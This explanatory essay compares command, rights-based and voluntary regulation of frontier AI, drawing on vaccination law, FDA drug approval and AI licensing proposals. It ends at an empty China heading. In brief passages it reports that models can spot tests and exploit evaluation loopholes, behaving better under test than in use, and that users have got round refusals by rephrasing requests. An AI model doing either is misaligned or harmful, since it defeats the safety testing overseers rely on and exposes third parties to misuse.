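# How states regulate frontier AI: command, rights-based and voluntary models

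## What distinguishes command, rights-based and voluntary regulation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model is a program that learned patterns from very large amounts of text, images or other data. It can write, translate, produce computer code or answer chemistry questions without being designed separately for each task. Companies offer these models as chatbots, build them into other products, and run them as agents, which act on a computer with little human supervision. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Most of the models that other products depend on come from the United States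 and China.

Governments have three broad models for controlling the risks of frontier AI, and have tried all three in public health. In command regulation, the state requires, licenses or forbids conduct, and punishes disobedience. Rights-based regulation sets out what nobody may do to a person, and lets people enforce those protections against companies and the state. Under a voluntary approach, companies promise safety measures, alone or by agreement with government, and face no legal penalty if they break those promises.

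### Why frontier AI is hard to regulate

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, sets out three difficulties. It uses "frontier AI" in a narrower sense, for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The definition says "could" because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. Lawmakers must still decide which models count. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the computation used in training, with a threshold of about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. That threshold has become less reliable because developers now also improve results by using more computation while a model is in use.

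Their first difficulty is that capabilities appear unexpectedly. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computation, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic or unscrambling words, have seemed to arrive in jumps, though some researchers dispute that the jumps are real. More skills turn up after release. Users found that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and access to a search engine or a calculator can improve its performance without any change to the model. An inspector therefore examines a product that even its maker does not fully understand. Testing has not caught up since 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed.

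Misuse is also hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but some users have got round the refusals merely by putting the request in the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Such attacks have become harder, though still possible. A deeper obstacle is that the same output can be useful or harmful depending on facts the developer cannot see. For example, persuasive copy works equally well in a company newsletter and a propaganda campaign.

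Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. Using a trained model costs far less than making one, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 posed severe dangers, but by 2025 several developers were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

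Commercial incentives add to these technical problems. Developers know more than regulators about training data and internal tests, and much of the potential harm falls on third parties rather than on the developer. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Major laws take years to pass, while capabilities change from month to month. Regulators therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

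### Four questions, applied to a new medicine

The models differ in who must prove safety or danger, who may say no, what happens after a breach, and who can complain. The table compares a simple version of each model on these points, using the example of a company that has developed a new painkiller.

| | Command | Rights-based | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove safety or danger? | The company, before it sells anything | Usually the patient, who must show that someone infringed a right | Nobody; the company chooses what evidence to gather |
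| Who may say no? | A state agency | The patient, to the treatment; a court, to an unlawful practice | The company |
| What follows a breach? | Fines, seizure of stock, loss of the licence, perhaps prison | Compensation, or a court order to stop | Bad publicity, lost custom, perhaps expulsion from a trade body |
| Who can complain? | Anyone may alert the agency, but the agency decides whether to act | The patient, against the company or the state | Anyone, though nobody has a duty to answer |

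The command column describes approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until a state agency has judged its evidence sufficient. Command regulation can also put the burden of proof on the state. For example, a state may allow a painkiller onto the market and forbid it only if officials show that it is dangerous. Both are forms of command because the state gives an order and punishes anyone who ignores it.

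The rights-based answers depend on which rights the law recognises. A right to know the risks and refuse treatment protects the patient before anything goes wrong, and it applies against both the manufacturer and a government that wants to compel treatment. A right to compensation helps only people who have been harmed, know it, and can trace the harm to its source. Legislatures can make that easier by requiring the company to prove that it did nothing wrong.

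Ordinary law still applies under voluntary regulation. A patient poisoned by a painkiller can still sue, and fraud is still a crime, but breaking a voluntary promise carries no penalty in itself. The same is true for AI companies, which are already subject to contract, negligence and criminal law. It is uncertain how well those laws fit AI, because responsibility for a harm may be shared among the developer of a model, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the person who used it.

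Safety and danger are especially hard to prove for frontier AI. A clinical trial can show within known margins how often a painkiller damages the liver, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A law might keep every new frontier model off the market if it required conclusive proof of safety, or let them all through if it required conclusive proof of danger before restricting any. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much evidence is enough and who decides. The right to complain is also limited, because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker.

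### The harm principle and paternalism

Some opponents of command regulation object that the state should not protect adults from their own choices. The classic source is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason with him, persuade him or entreat him, but they may not force him. Mill did not apply this principle to children or to societies he considered backward.

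Philosophers call this the harm principle. It states a necessary condition for coercion, but people often mistake it for a sufficient one, as Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*. Mill's example was the candidate who wins a competitive examination. The losers suffer, and society rightly does nothing. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later added conditions that turn the principle into a positive case for a law. The harm must be substantial, the prohibition must be likely to prevent it, and there must be no equally effective alternative that does less damage to other values.

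Mill applied his principle to dangerous substances in the closing chapter of *On Liberty*. He called selling a "social act", which society may in principle regulate. But a law meant to make a product hard to obtain mainly restricts the buyer, who may want it for an innocent purpose. Mill would let the state require a warning label, because he thought no buyer could wish not to know that a drug is poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, since this would make the drug always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. To guard against poisoners, he proposed that sellers keep a register of each buyer's name and address, the quantity sold and the stated purpose. He also warned that governments are far more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, since almost any freedom can make some crime easier. Mill would probably have rejected approval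 regulation for a painkiller that endangers only the adult who takes it.

A law of that kind is paternalistic, meaning that it restricts people for their own good rather than to protect others. *Paternalism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the concept as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes they will be better off. The entry also covers laws that restrict one group to protect another. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers but is still paternalistic, because smokers who know the facts have consented to the risk. A ban on polluting the air has a different basis, because the people who breathe the air have not consented.

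Rules against the gravest risks of frontier AI resemble the pollution case. Someone who dies in an epidemic that began with an engineered pathogen did not choose to use the model that helped design it. Such rules are not paternalistic, because they protect people from harm caused by others' choices. Nor is a policy paternalistic merely because it is compulsory. *Kantian political philosophy, coercion, and public health* notes that many defenders of vaccine mandates rely on the harm principle, because an unvaccinated person can infect others.

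Still, the label is sometimes right. A law that limited how long adults may talk to an AI companion, to spare them loneliness, would be plainly paternalistic. Other cases are less clear. Johnson and colleagues observe that in public health it is often difficult to separate a policy that protects the person it restricts from one that protects everybody else, and philosophers disagree about what to call a law that legislators passed for paternalistic reasons when other good reasons would have sufficed. Calling a rule paternalistic also doesn't settle whether it is justified, since some philosophers defend paternalism about health on the ground that nearly everyone wants to be healthy. Even where third parties are at risk, the part of Mill's objection that concerns the buyer still holds. Safeguards that keep a biology model from a terrorist may also keep it from a vaccine researcher, which is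 a real loss of liberty.

### Bradford's three digital empires

A better-known division, by jurisdiction, comes from *Digital Empires* (2023) by Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University. She describes the American model as market-driven, the Chinese as state-driven and the European as rights-driven. In her account, the United States has trusted markets, prized free speech and innovation, and expected government to step in mainly for national security. China uses technology to pursue economic growth and secure the Communist Party's control, with private companies carrying out surveillance and censorship for the state. The European Union regulates to uphold fundamental rights, democratic institutions and a fair distribution of the gains. Bradford does not claim that any of these models is pure, but she says each jurisdiction falls back on its own principles when it has to make a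 hard trade-off. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has criticised that claim.

Bradford classifies whole jurisdictions by the interests they put first across the digital economy, whereas command, rights-based and voluntary regulation differ in the legal means by which a particular rule takes effect. Her types therefore match these three models poorly. A market-driven government may ask companies for no promises at all, and so lack even a voluntary approach. State-driven policy includes much besides command. Beijing, for example, long regulated its technology companies lightly and gave them generous subsidies.

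Bradford gives further examples in an interview with the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023). The rights-driven EU relied for years on non-binding codes against hate speech and disinformation, and added binding duties for large online platforms only in 2022. China modelled its data protection law on the EU's, but with exceptions for state surveillance, so it restrains companies much more than it restrains the government. The law therefore meets only half of the definition of rights-based regulation used here. Britain, which she counts as mainly rights-driven with some market-driven features, drafted an online safety bill that was in some respects stricter than the EU's rules.

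### Laws that mix the models

Most working systems combine the models, partly because each is weak where another is strong. Schmit and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance*, compare binding law with "soft law", meaning standards that companies usually follow by choice. Soft law adapts faster, but it lacks the penalties of binding law and has few means of enforcement. They would still begin with soft law, on the harm-reduction principle that an imperfect measure that works now may be better than an ideal one that arrives too late. Anderljung and colleagues also call self-regulation an important first step, but they doubt that it will suffice without a licensing system or an authority able to penalise companies. Schmit and colleagues also want legal incentives behind the voluntary standards, so the remaining disagreement is about how much safety to expect from voluntary commitments in the meantime,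 when a company that keeps them may lose its lead.

American health care already has a mixture of this kind. The Joint Commission, an accreditation body, writes standards for health care facilities, and federal and state regulators use its accreditation in their own oversight. Legislators can do something similar with safety frameworks, which are developers' written plans for testing their models for severe risks and responding when a risk threshold is reached. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, mostly without being legally required to. When a law requires companies to publish the rules they wrote themselves, follow them and submit to checks on them, the result is enforced self-regulation.

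The names of the three models describe what a law mainly relies on. A painkiller on sale today has typically passed an agency's review, a patient may refuse it or sue over it, and its maker may have signed an industry code on advertising. It is fair to call that system command regulation, because the company could not sell the drug without the agency's approval. A safety framework is harder to classify, because the company decides what it contains and the state only punishes departures from it.

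## Command in public health: compulsory vaccination and drug approval

Compulsory vaccination and drug approval show the benefits and drawbacks of command regulation. In the first, the state orders people to accept a medical procedure, and in the second, it forbids companies to sell a medicine without permission. Defenders of both argue that persuasion leaves too many people at risk. An unvaccinated adult can infect a baby, and nobody can tell whether a medicine is poisonous by looking at the bottle. A general rule also prevents free-riding, such as when a family relies on its neighbours' vaccinations or a company skips the tests its rivals pay for.

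### The record of compulsory vaccination

Smallpox killed between a seventh and a quarter of the people who caught it. In 1798 the English doctor Edward Jenner published evidence that infection with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, protected people against it. Parliament made vaccination free for the poor in 1840 and compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853. In the twelve years of records before compulsion, smallpox killed an average of 408 people per million each year. Over the next 42 years, which included the great epidemic of 1871–72, the average was 126. Noel Humphreys presented these figures to statisticians in 1897. *Royal Statistical Society*, an account of the meeting in the medical journal *The Hospital*, adds that most of the fall was among children under ten, the group that infant vaccination mainly protected.

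Compulsion can't explain the whole decline in smallpox deaths. *The decline of adult smallpox in eighteenth-century London* dates a rapid fall in the city's smallpox burials to the years after 1800, when vaccination was voluntary and many people went without it. The evidence that the vaccine itself worked is stronger. In 1901 the Metropolitan Borough of Holborn's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Holborn* compiled figures from recent outbreaks in London and ten other places. Among patients under ten, 10 of the 622 vaccinated children died, against 668 of the 2,047 unvaccinated. The unvaccinated children may already have been poorer or sicklier, but that could hardly explain a twentyfold difference in the death rate.

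Glasgow's experience suggests that enough people would have accepted vaccination without compulsion, but only late. More than 400 people there caught smallpox between April and December 1900, yet only about 8,000 people over the age of ten, in a city of more than 750,000, had themselves revaccinated. Over 400,000 did so the next year, as the disease spread quickly. The doctor cited for these figures in *Progress in State Medicine* (1903) wanted Britain to require revaccination, as Germany had done for schoolchildren since 1874. Opponents credited Germany's low smallpox rates to better isolation hospitals, but according to *Fevers* (1904), a British inspector found hardly any provision for isolation there; Berlin, with nearly two million people, had twelve smallpox beds.

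### Enforcement and resistance in Leicester

Under the 1853 Act a parent who refused vaccination faced a single penalty. In 1867 Parliament allowed courts to fine the same parent repeatedly until the child was vaccinated (Porter and Porter, 1988, *The Politics of Prevention*). It also ordered the Poor Law guardians, the local boards that ran poor relief, to prosecute. From 1871 every district had to employ a vaccination officer.

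Even then, no official could vaccinate a child against the parents' will. The Royal Commission on Vaccination's *A Report on Vaccination and Its Results*, based on an inquiry from 1889 to 1896, explained that the law was compulsory only in that refusal carried a fine, with seizure of goods or prison for those who did not pay. The threat was enough for most families. Over at least ten years from July 1879, courts in England and Wales fined 11,408 people, of whom 115 went to prison. Prosperous objectors could afford to pay, so repeated fines were hardest on working-class and lower-middle-class parents.

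Some of the parents' fears were well founded. Vaccinators usually took their material from the arm of a recently vaccinated child, and in 1871 the surgeon Jonathan Hutchinson gave a parliamentary committee evidence that this had transmitted syphilis. Vaccine grown on calves avoided the danger but did not become standard until the 1890s, so for some twenty years the state punished parents for refusing a procedure that it knew how to make safer.

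Leicester became the centre of the resistance. The epidemic of the early 1870s killed more than 300 people in the town, although its medical officer believed that vaccination had been carried out diligently, and many residents concluded that the vaccine did not work. Ross (1967), in *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement 1853-1889*, reports that prosecutions rose from 2 in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881. That is hard to reconcile with the royal commission's national average of about 1,100 fines a year, unless many prosecutions ended without a fine. Courts sent 61 people from Leicester to prison between 1869 and 1884, most of whom could have paid a fine instead. The share of children born in the town who were vaccinated fell from 84 per cent in 1873 (3,730 of 4,446) to 36 per cent in 1883 (1,732 of 4,819).

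The town developed a substitute known as the Leicester Method. Officials moved smallpox patients to hospital, quarantined their contacts, and disinfected their homes. The method also relied on command, because a local Act of 1879 obliged householders and doctors to report each case or face a penalty of up to ten pounds. It still used vaccine. Glover, in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894), pointed out that the medical officer, the inspectors and the nurses had all been revaccinated, and that officials pressed the rest of a patient's household to do the same. Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, place the Leicester Method in the history of ring vaccination, which targets the contacts of each case and later helped to eradicate smallpox. In the town's epidemic of 1892–93, *Progress in Medicine* counted 1 death among 178 vaccinated patients and 19 among 153 unvaccinated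 ones.

The royal commission thought it unsafe to rely on isolation alone, partly because most Leicester adults had been vaccinated as children, so nobody had yet tried the method on an unprotected town. But it found that Parliament could not make local officials enforce the law. Of the 620 districts that answered its inquiry, 122 were not enforcing it, though 46 of those said they were waiting for the commission to report. A court had jailed the guardians of Keighley, in Yorkshire, for refusing to prosecute, and they still refused after their release. The commission feared that prosecutions ordered from London would meet so much resistance that fewer children would be vaccinated. It wanted whichever penalties would get the most children vaccinated, so it recommended ending repeated fines and exempting parents with a conscientious objection.

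Parliament largely followed this advice in the Vaccination Act of 1898, according to Indiana University Libraries' *United Kingdom*. Under the Act's conscience clause, parents escaped the penalty if they satisfied magistrates, within four months of a birth, that they sincerely believed vaccination would harm the child. According to Hansard (1901), a minister told the Commons that of the children born in Leicester over eighteen months, 388 had been vaccinated and 534 had certificates of exemption. Since the town had more than 4,800 births a year even in the 1880s, most parents must have neither vaccinated their children nor obtained exemptions. From 1907 a parent needed only to sign a declaration, and The Hospital's *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907) argued that this would in effect end compulsion. The legal duty to vaccinate lasted until 1948.

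Objectors could fairly say that punishment had failed in Leicester, but defenders of compulsion could point to Gloucester, where the guardians stopped prosecuting in 1887 and most children were soon unvaccinated. Smallpox arrived in 1895 and, by Holborn's figures, killed 279 of the 680 unvaccinated patients under ten, against 1 of the 26 vaccinated ones. The unvaccinated children had not chosen to go unprotected, which weakens any argument that considers only the parents' liberty.

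### Jacobson v. Massachusetts and Buck v. Bell

US courts had to decide how far such orders could go. Massachusetts let local boards of health require vaccination when they judged it necessary for public health, and fined adults five dollars if they refused. During an outbreak in 1902, the Cambridge board ordered residents to be vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that vaccination had made him seriously ill as a child. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld his fine by seven votes to two.

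Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned in his opinion that the Constitution does not give anyone a right to be free from restraint at all times. A community may protect itself against an epidemic, and one person's liberty cannot include a right to endanger everyone else. Jacobson had offered to prove that vaccination was useless and dangerous. Harlan replied that most people and most doctors believed otherwise, and that the legislature could choose between competing medical theories without a court deciding which was true.

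Harlan also set limits. Courts could strike down a health measure that had no "real or substantial relation" to public health or that plainly violated fundamental rights. They could also intervene if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. The Court declined to read the law as requiring vaccination for an adult whose health made it dangerous, though it found that Jacobson had not shown this applied to him. The penalty in the case was a small fine, and the Court did not rule that officials could vaccinate people by force.

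Twenty-two years later the Court used *Jacobson* to justify forced sterilisation. A 1924 Virginia law allowed state institutions to sterilise inmates they considered "feeble-minded" and likely to pass the condition on. Carrie Buck's institution chose her as the first. She was a young woman who had been committed after she became pregnant. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the justices approved the operation by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a state which could demand its best citizens' lives in war could ask a lesser sacrifice of people who, as he put it, already sapped its strength. Citing only *Jacobson*, he wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

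Holmes kept Harlan's general principle but dropped its limits. Jacobson had faced a five-dollar fine for refusing a familiar vaccine during a visible epidemic, whereas Buck faced irreversible surgery because of a prediction about children she had not had. The diagnosis failed even on its own terms, since her daughter, whom a social worker had judged abnormal as a baby, later made the honour roll at school. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws of this kind. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled the decision, though later cases have undermined most of its reasoning. Defenders of command can rightly answer that *Buck* was a misuse of *Jacobson*, but the misuse was easy because *Jacobson* had established that courts should defer to legislatures on medical questions.

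### How American drug approval grew out of disasters

Congress built drug approval in two stages, each after a poisoning. In 1937 S. E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent. The company tested the mixture for flavour and appearance but not for safety, which no law required. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered most of what was left, but their legal ground for seizing it was only that the company had called the product an elixir, which implied alcohol, when it contained none.

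The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The agency then had sixty days to object, and it could extend that period. If it did not object in time, the company could sell the drug.

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, where some women took it for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, found the safety evidence weak. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time, and asked for more data after reading a report that linked the drug to nerve damage. In late 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia connected it with severe birth defects. About 10,000 children were affected worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where the company had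 given the drug to more than a thousand doctors in what it described as trials.

Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of 1962. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could go on sale, whereas previously a drug could be sold if the agency did not object. Companies had to show that a drug was safe and, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that it worked. They also generally had to obtain consent from people in trials. The requirement to prove effectiveness was the largest change, although it had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative and which Kelsey had blocked under the old law.

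These disasters also weaken the objection that drug approval is merely paternalistic. Mill's buyer is an adult who knows the risk and accepts it. The families who gave children the elixir did not know of any risk, and the children injured by thalidomide were still unborn when their mothers took it.

### From the developer's evidence to the agency's veto

Approval regulation combines required testing with the power to veto a product based on the results. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine proposals to copy this system for AI and stress that the combination matters more than either part. Governments often require tests without having to approve the product, and many licences don't depend on a test. The FDA itself uses the veto selectively. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) notes that the agency inspects food products but generally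 does not approve them before sale.

For a medicine, the process begins with laboratory and animal tests. The company then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people, and may start after thirty days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. Phase I trials usually give the drug to a small number of healthy volunteers to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase II trials test it on patients with the disease. Phase III trials often enrol hundreds or thousands of patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

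If the results look good enough, the company submits a new drug application containing the trial data, manufacturing details and the proposed label. FDA scientists analyse the data themselves, inspectors may visit the factory, and the agency sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice. It can approve the drug for particular uses or refuse it and explain what is missing. After a refusal, the company can run more trials, ask for a hearing or eventually go to court. After approval, the agency can order further studies, change the warnings or take the drug off the market.

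The FDA's veto affects how companies behave long before the agency uses it. The agency usually demands stronger evidence than a company would want for itself, so companies test more than they otherwise would. They also have reason to be honest about a drug already on sale, since most of their profits come from newer products, which will need the same agency's approval. The system's main expense is the trials rather than the final decision.

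### Peltzman and the missing drugs

Delay and expense can also cause deaths. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that American companies introduced about 40 drugs with new active ingredients each year before the 1962 amendments and about 16 each year afterwards. He used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict how many would have been introduced without the law, and attributed the shortfall to regulation. He also found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

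Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries as well. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. So the decline had some cause besides American law, perhaps a shortage of promising discoveries, but the law probably made it steeper in the United States.

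Another reply was that Peltzman's count of new active ingredients treated breakthroughs and near copies of existing drugs alike, although losing a near copy does patients much less harm. When the FDA had experts review more than 3,000 products that it had allowed on the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged about a third of them ineffective. The amendments therefore removed some worthless drugs and kept others from appearing, but a count of new drugs treats every missing drug as a loss.

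The size of Peltzman's estimate is doubtful, but these replies don't refute his underlying complaint. An official who approves a dangerous drug will face the victims and probably a congressional hearing. Patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them, so the official who delayed it rarely gets blamed. An agency with these incentives will tend to be too cautious, even if its staff are able and honest.

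### AIDS activists and faster access

People with AIDS knew they were waiting for effective drugs. The first, AZT, reached the market in March 1987, after researchers stopped a placebo trial early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with 1 on the drug. AZT was expensive and toxic, and patients wanted alternatives. In October 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators from ACT UP, a protest group founded the year before, and its allies surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland.

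The activists had a scientific argument as well as a moral one. Desperate patients who feared they were on a placebo would have their pills analysed, share them or secretly take other drugs, which would ruin the results. Activists who had taught themselves virology and statistics argued that trials would produce better evidence if they had broader entry rules and if patients could get experimental drugs outside them. Several leading researchers came to agree, and activists gained seats on the committees that planned government trials.

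The FDA had already begun to loosen its rules in 1987, partly under pressure from a deregulating White House, and now went further. From 1989, thousands of patients who could not join the trials of a second drug, ddI, received it anyway. In 1992 the agency formalised accelerated approval, which let it approve a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells. The company then had to confirm that patients actually did better. Congress also let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and review times fell.

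Faster approval also had drawbacks. In a large European trial reported in 1993, giving AZT to people who did not yet have symptoms did not help them live longer, despite encouraging blood counts. The next year, some of the activists who had fought for faster approval asked the FDA not to rush through saquinavir, a new type of AIDS drug, until a larger trial had shown what it did. The agency had come to require less evidence before a dying person could try a drug, but the activists had never wanted it to stop requiring evidence altogether.

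### What made command work

Drug approval depends on officials being able to measure hazards. Carpenter and Ezell give liver damage as an example, because many drugs strain the liver and doctors have established ways to detect the harm and estimate how often it occurs. The regulator can also identify the molecule and the company responsible, and can see that trials are taking place. Insurers generally refuse to pay for unapproved drugs, which leaves little profit in evading the law. Smallpox was similarly easy to observe, since doctors could recognise most cases and count the dead.

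The order also has to require something that works. By 1853 doctors had used vaccination for half a century, whereas Virginia had no comparable evidence that sterilisation would prevent any of the problems it blamed on heredity. Command was also weaker when a good remedy was poorly delivered. John Simon, the government's chief medical officer from the 1850s, found many English vaccinators unskilled. He believed that once the state made vaccination compulsory, the public had a right to expect the best, and he set up training, inspections and a better supply of vaccine. Kelsey's success likewise depended on an agency with staff who could find the gaps in a company's evidence and were willing to hold out against the company.

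People also need a real chance to contest an order. English parents eventually won an exemption, and AIDS patients changed how the FDA weighed risk against delay. Officials also learned from these critics about contaminated vaccine and badly designed trials. But a formal right to object may achieve nothing. Carrie Buck had a hearing, a lawyer and appeals that reached the Supreme Court, where Holmes praised Virginia's care. Her lawyer called no witnesses in her defence, and the legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that the lawyer was a former director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her and a friend of the law's author.

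## Command applied to frontier AI: licences, state orders and bans

Supporters of command regulation for frontier AI argue that its worst harms would fall on people who never used the model. They also argue that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas an order binds all of them at once. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to slow down. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump disagreed, calling the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them.

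The remaining argument is that fines and lawsuits come only after the harm, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Even Carpenter and Ezell, who doubt that drug-style approval would suit AI today, accept that it may be hard to recover from the most severe risks once they materialise. If so, the state would have to act before the first disaster, whereas American drug law developed in response to disasters.

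### How a licence would work

Anderljung and colleagues describe what a licensing system would need. Experts from inside and outside the industry would write safety standards and revise them often. The regulator would learn what developers were doing from compulsory reports, audits and whistleblowers. It could fine companies that broke the standards, but a licence would let it check for compliance before any breach.

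A licence to deploy would resemble drug approval. The developer would test its model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design weapons, and test how reliably people could control it. Outside experts would also examine the model. The results would determine whether the developer could release it freely, only with safeguards or not at all. After release, the developer would have to monitor the model and repeat the assessment if users discovered important new capabilities. It would keep its licence only while it met the standards.

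A model can also cause harm before its release. Thieves may steal it, and staff and paid testers are already using it. A company may even keep a model private and use it to make inventions instead of selling it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered a second licence, for development. The applicant would have to protect the model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. American law already regulates some other research this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

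The same paper advised against licensing the models of 2023, because the burden would have been out of proportion to the risk. Premature rules might lock poor tests into law, hamper safety research, and protect large companies from new competitors. Licensing would be justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. The first condition is closer to being met now that several developers have been unable to rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

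The American proposal closest to approval regulation is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The bill would amount to approval regulation only if the department could also refuse a release.

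### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for approval?

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that drug regulation depends on and ask whether they hold for AI. The first is that the regulator can identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but a developer or customer can change what an AI model can do by retraining it on new data or connecting it to other software. The law must then say which changes make it a new product. In his earlier draft, Carpenter warns that too broad a definition would give inspectors so many products to examine that they miss the dangerous ones, while too narrow a definition would let dangerous models escape inspection. He suggests a standard set of tests that regulators could adapt to each new variant.

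Variation between versions of a model also weakens the evidence, since a test of one version may reveal little about the next. With a drug, researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same thing.

Regulators can identify the developers of the leading AI models fairly easily, because they are well known and the cost of training keeps their number small. But the business that deploys a model often did not build it, and may lack the expertise or access to test it properly. In medicine, doctors control how patients use an approved drug, and courts penalise careless prescribing. Equivalent institutions for AI are only beginning to form.

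Measurement is the biggest problem. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 about events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. With frontier AI, people may not even be able to list all the possible events. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Red-teaming resembles the stress tests that regulators use to check whether a bank would survive an imagined crisis. Both are limited by what the testers imagine. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

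A regulator need not forbid everything that someone can imagine going wrong. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest rule just because an exercise ended in an imagined catastrophe, and point out that people would respond to a developing danger. Still, without estimates of risk, an AI regulator would often have nothing to weigh against a model's benefits.

The regulator must also be able to check that companies have carried out the tests. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers disclose much less, and inconsistently. Even the drug system has gaps. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

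Unlicensed development should be easier to detect, at least at the frontier, because training a leading model takes a large data centre, and the company that runs it can see how much computing its customers use. Detection becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with less computing. A national licence also cannot control a laboratory abroad, and harm from a model can cross borders, so common international rules would matter more for AI than for drugs. Some people fear that countries would compete by lowering their standards. The history of medicines offers some reassurance, because Europe began with looser rules than the United States and moved towards the stricter American ones.

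Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, though governments could help create them. Under the 1906 law, the FDA's predecessors could only remove bad drugs from the market, and the science of testing developed over decades alongside the agency's powers. This is a good argument for starting with reporting and inspection, but it assumes that mistakes made along the way will be survivable, which supporters of early licensing doubt.

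### Compulsory reporting in the United States

The United States began by requiring AI developers to report to the government. President Biden imposed this duty in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The main requirement was that companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations report their training plans, who owned the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report those too.

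The order was a form of command because it required companies to disclose what they knew, but it gave officials no power to hold back a model, however bad its results. The reports were confidential, so it is hard to judge what officials learned from them.

The duty was also fragile because Congress had never voted on Biden's order, so a new president could revoke it without a vote. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day. His party's election platform had promised the repeal, saying the order hindered innovation.

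### China's security assessments

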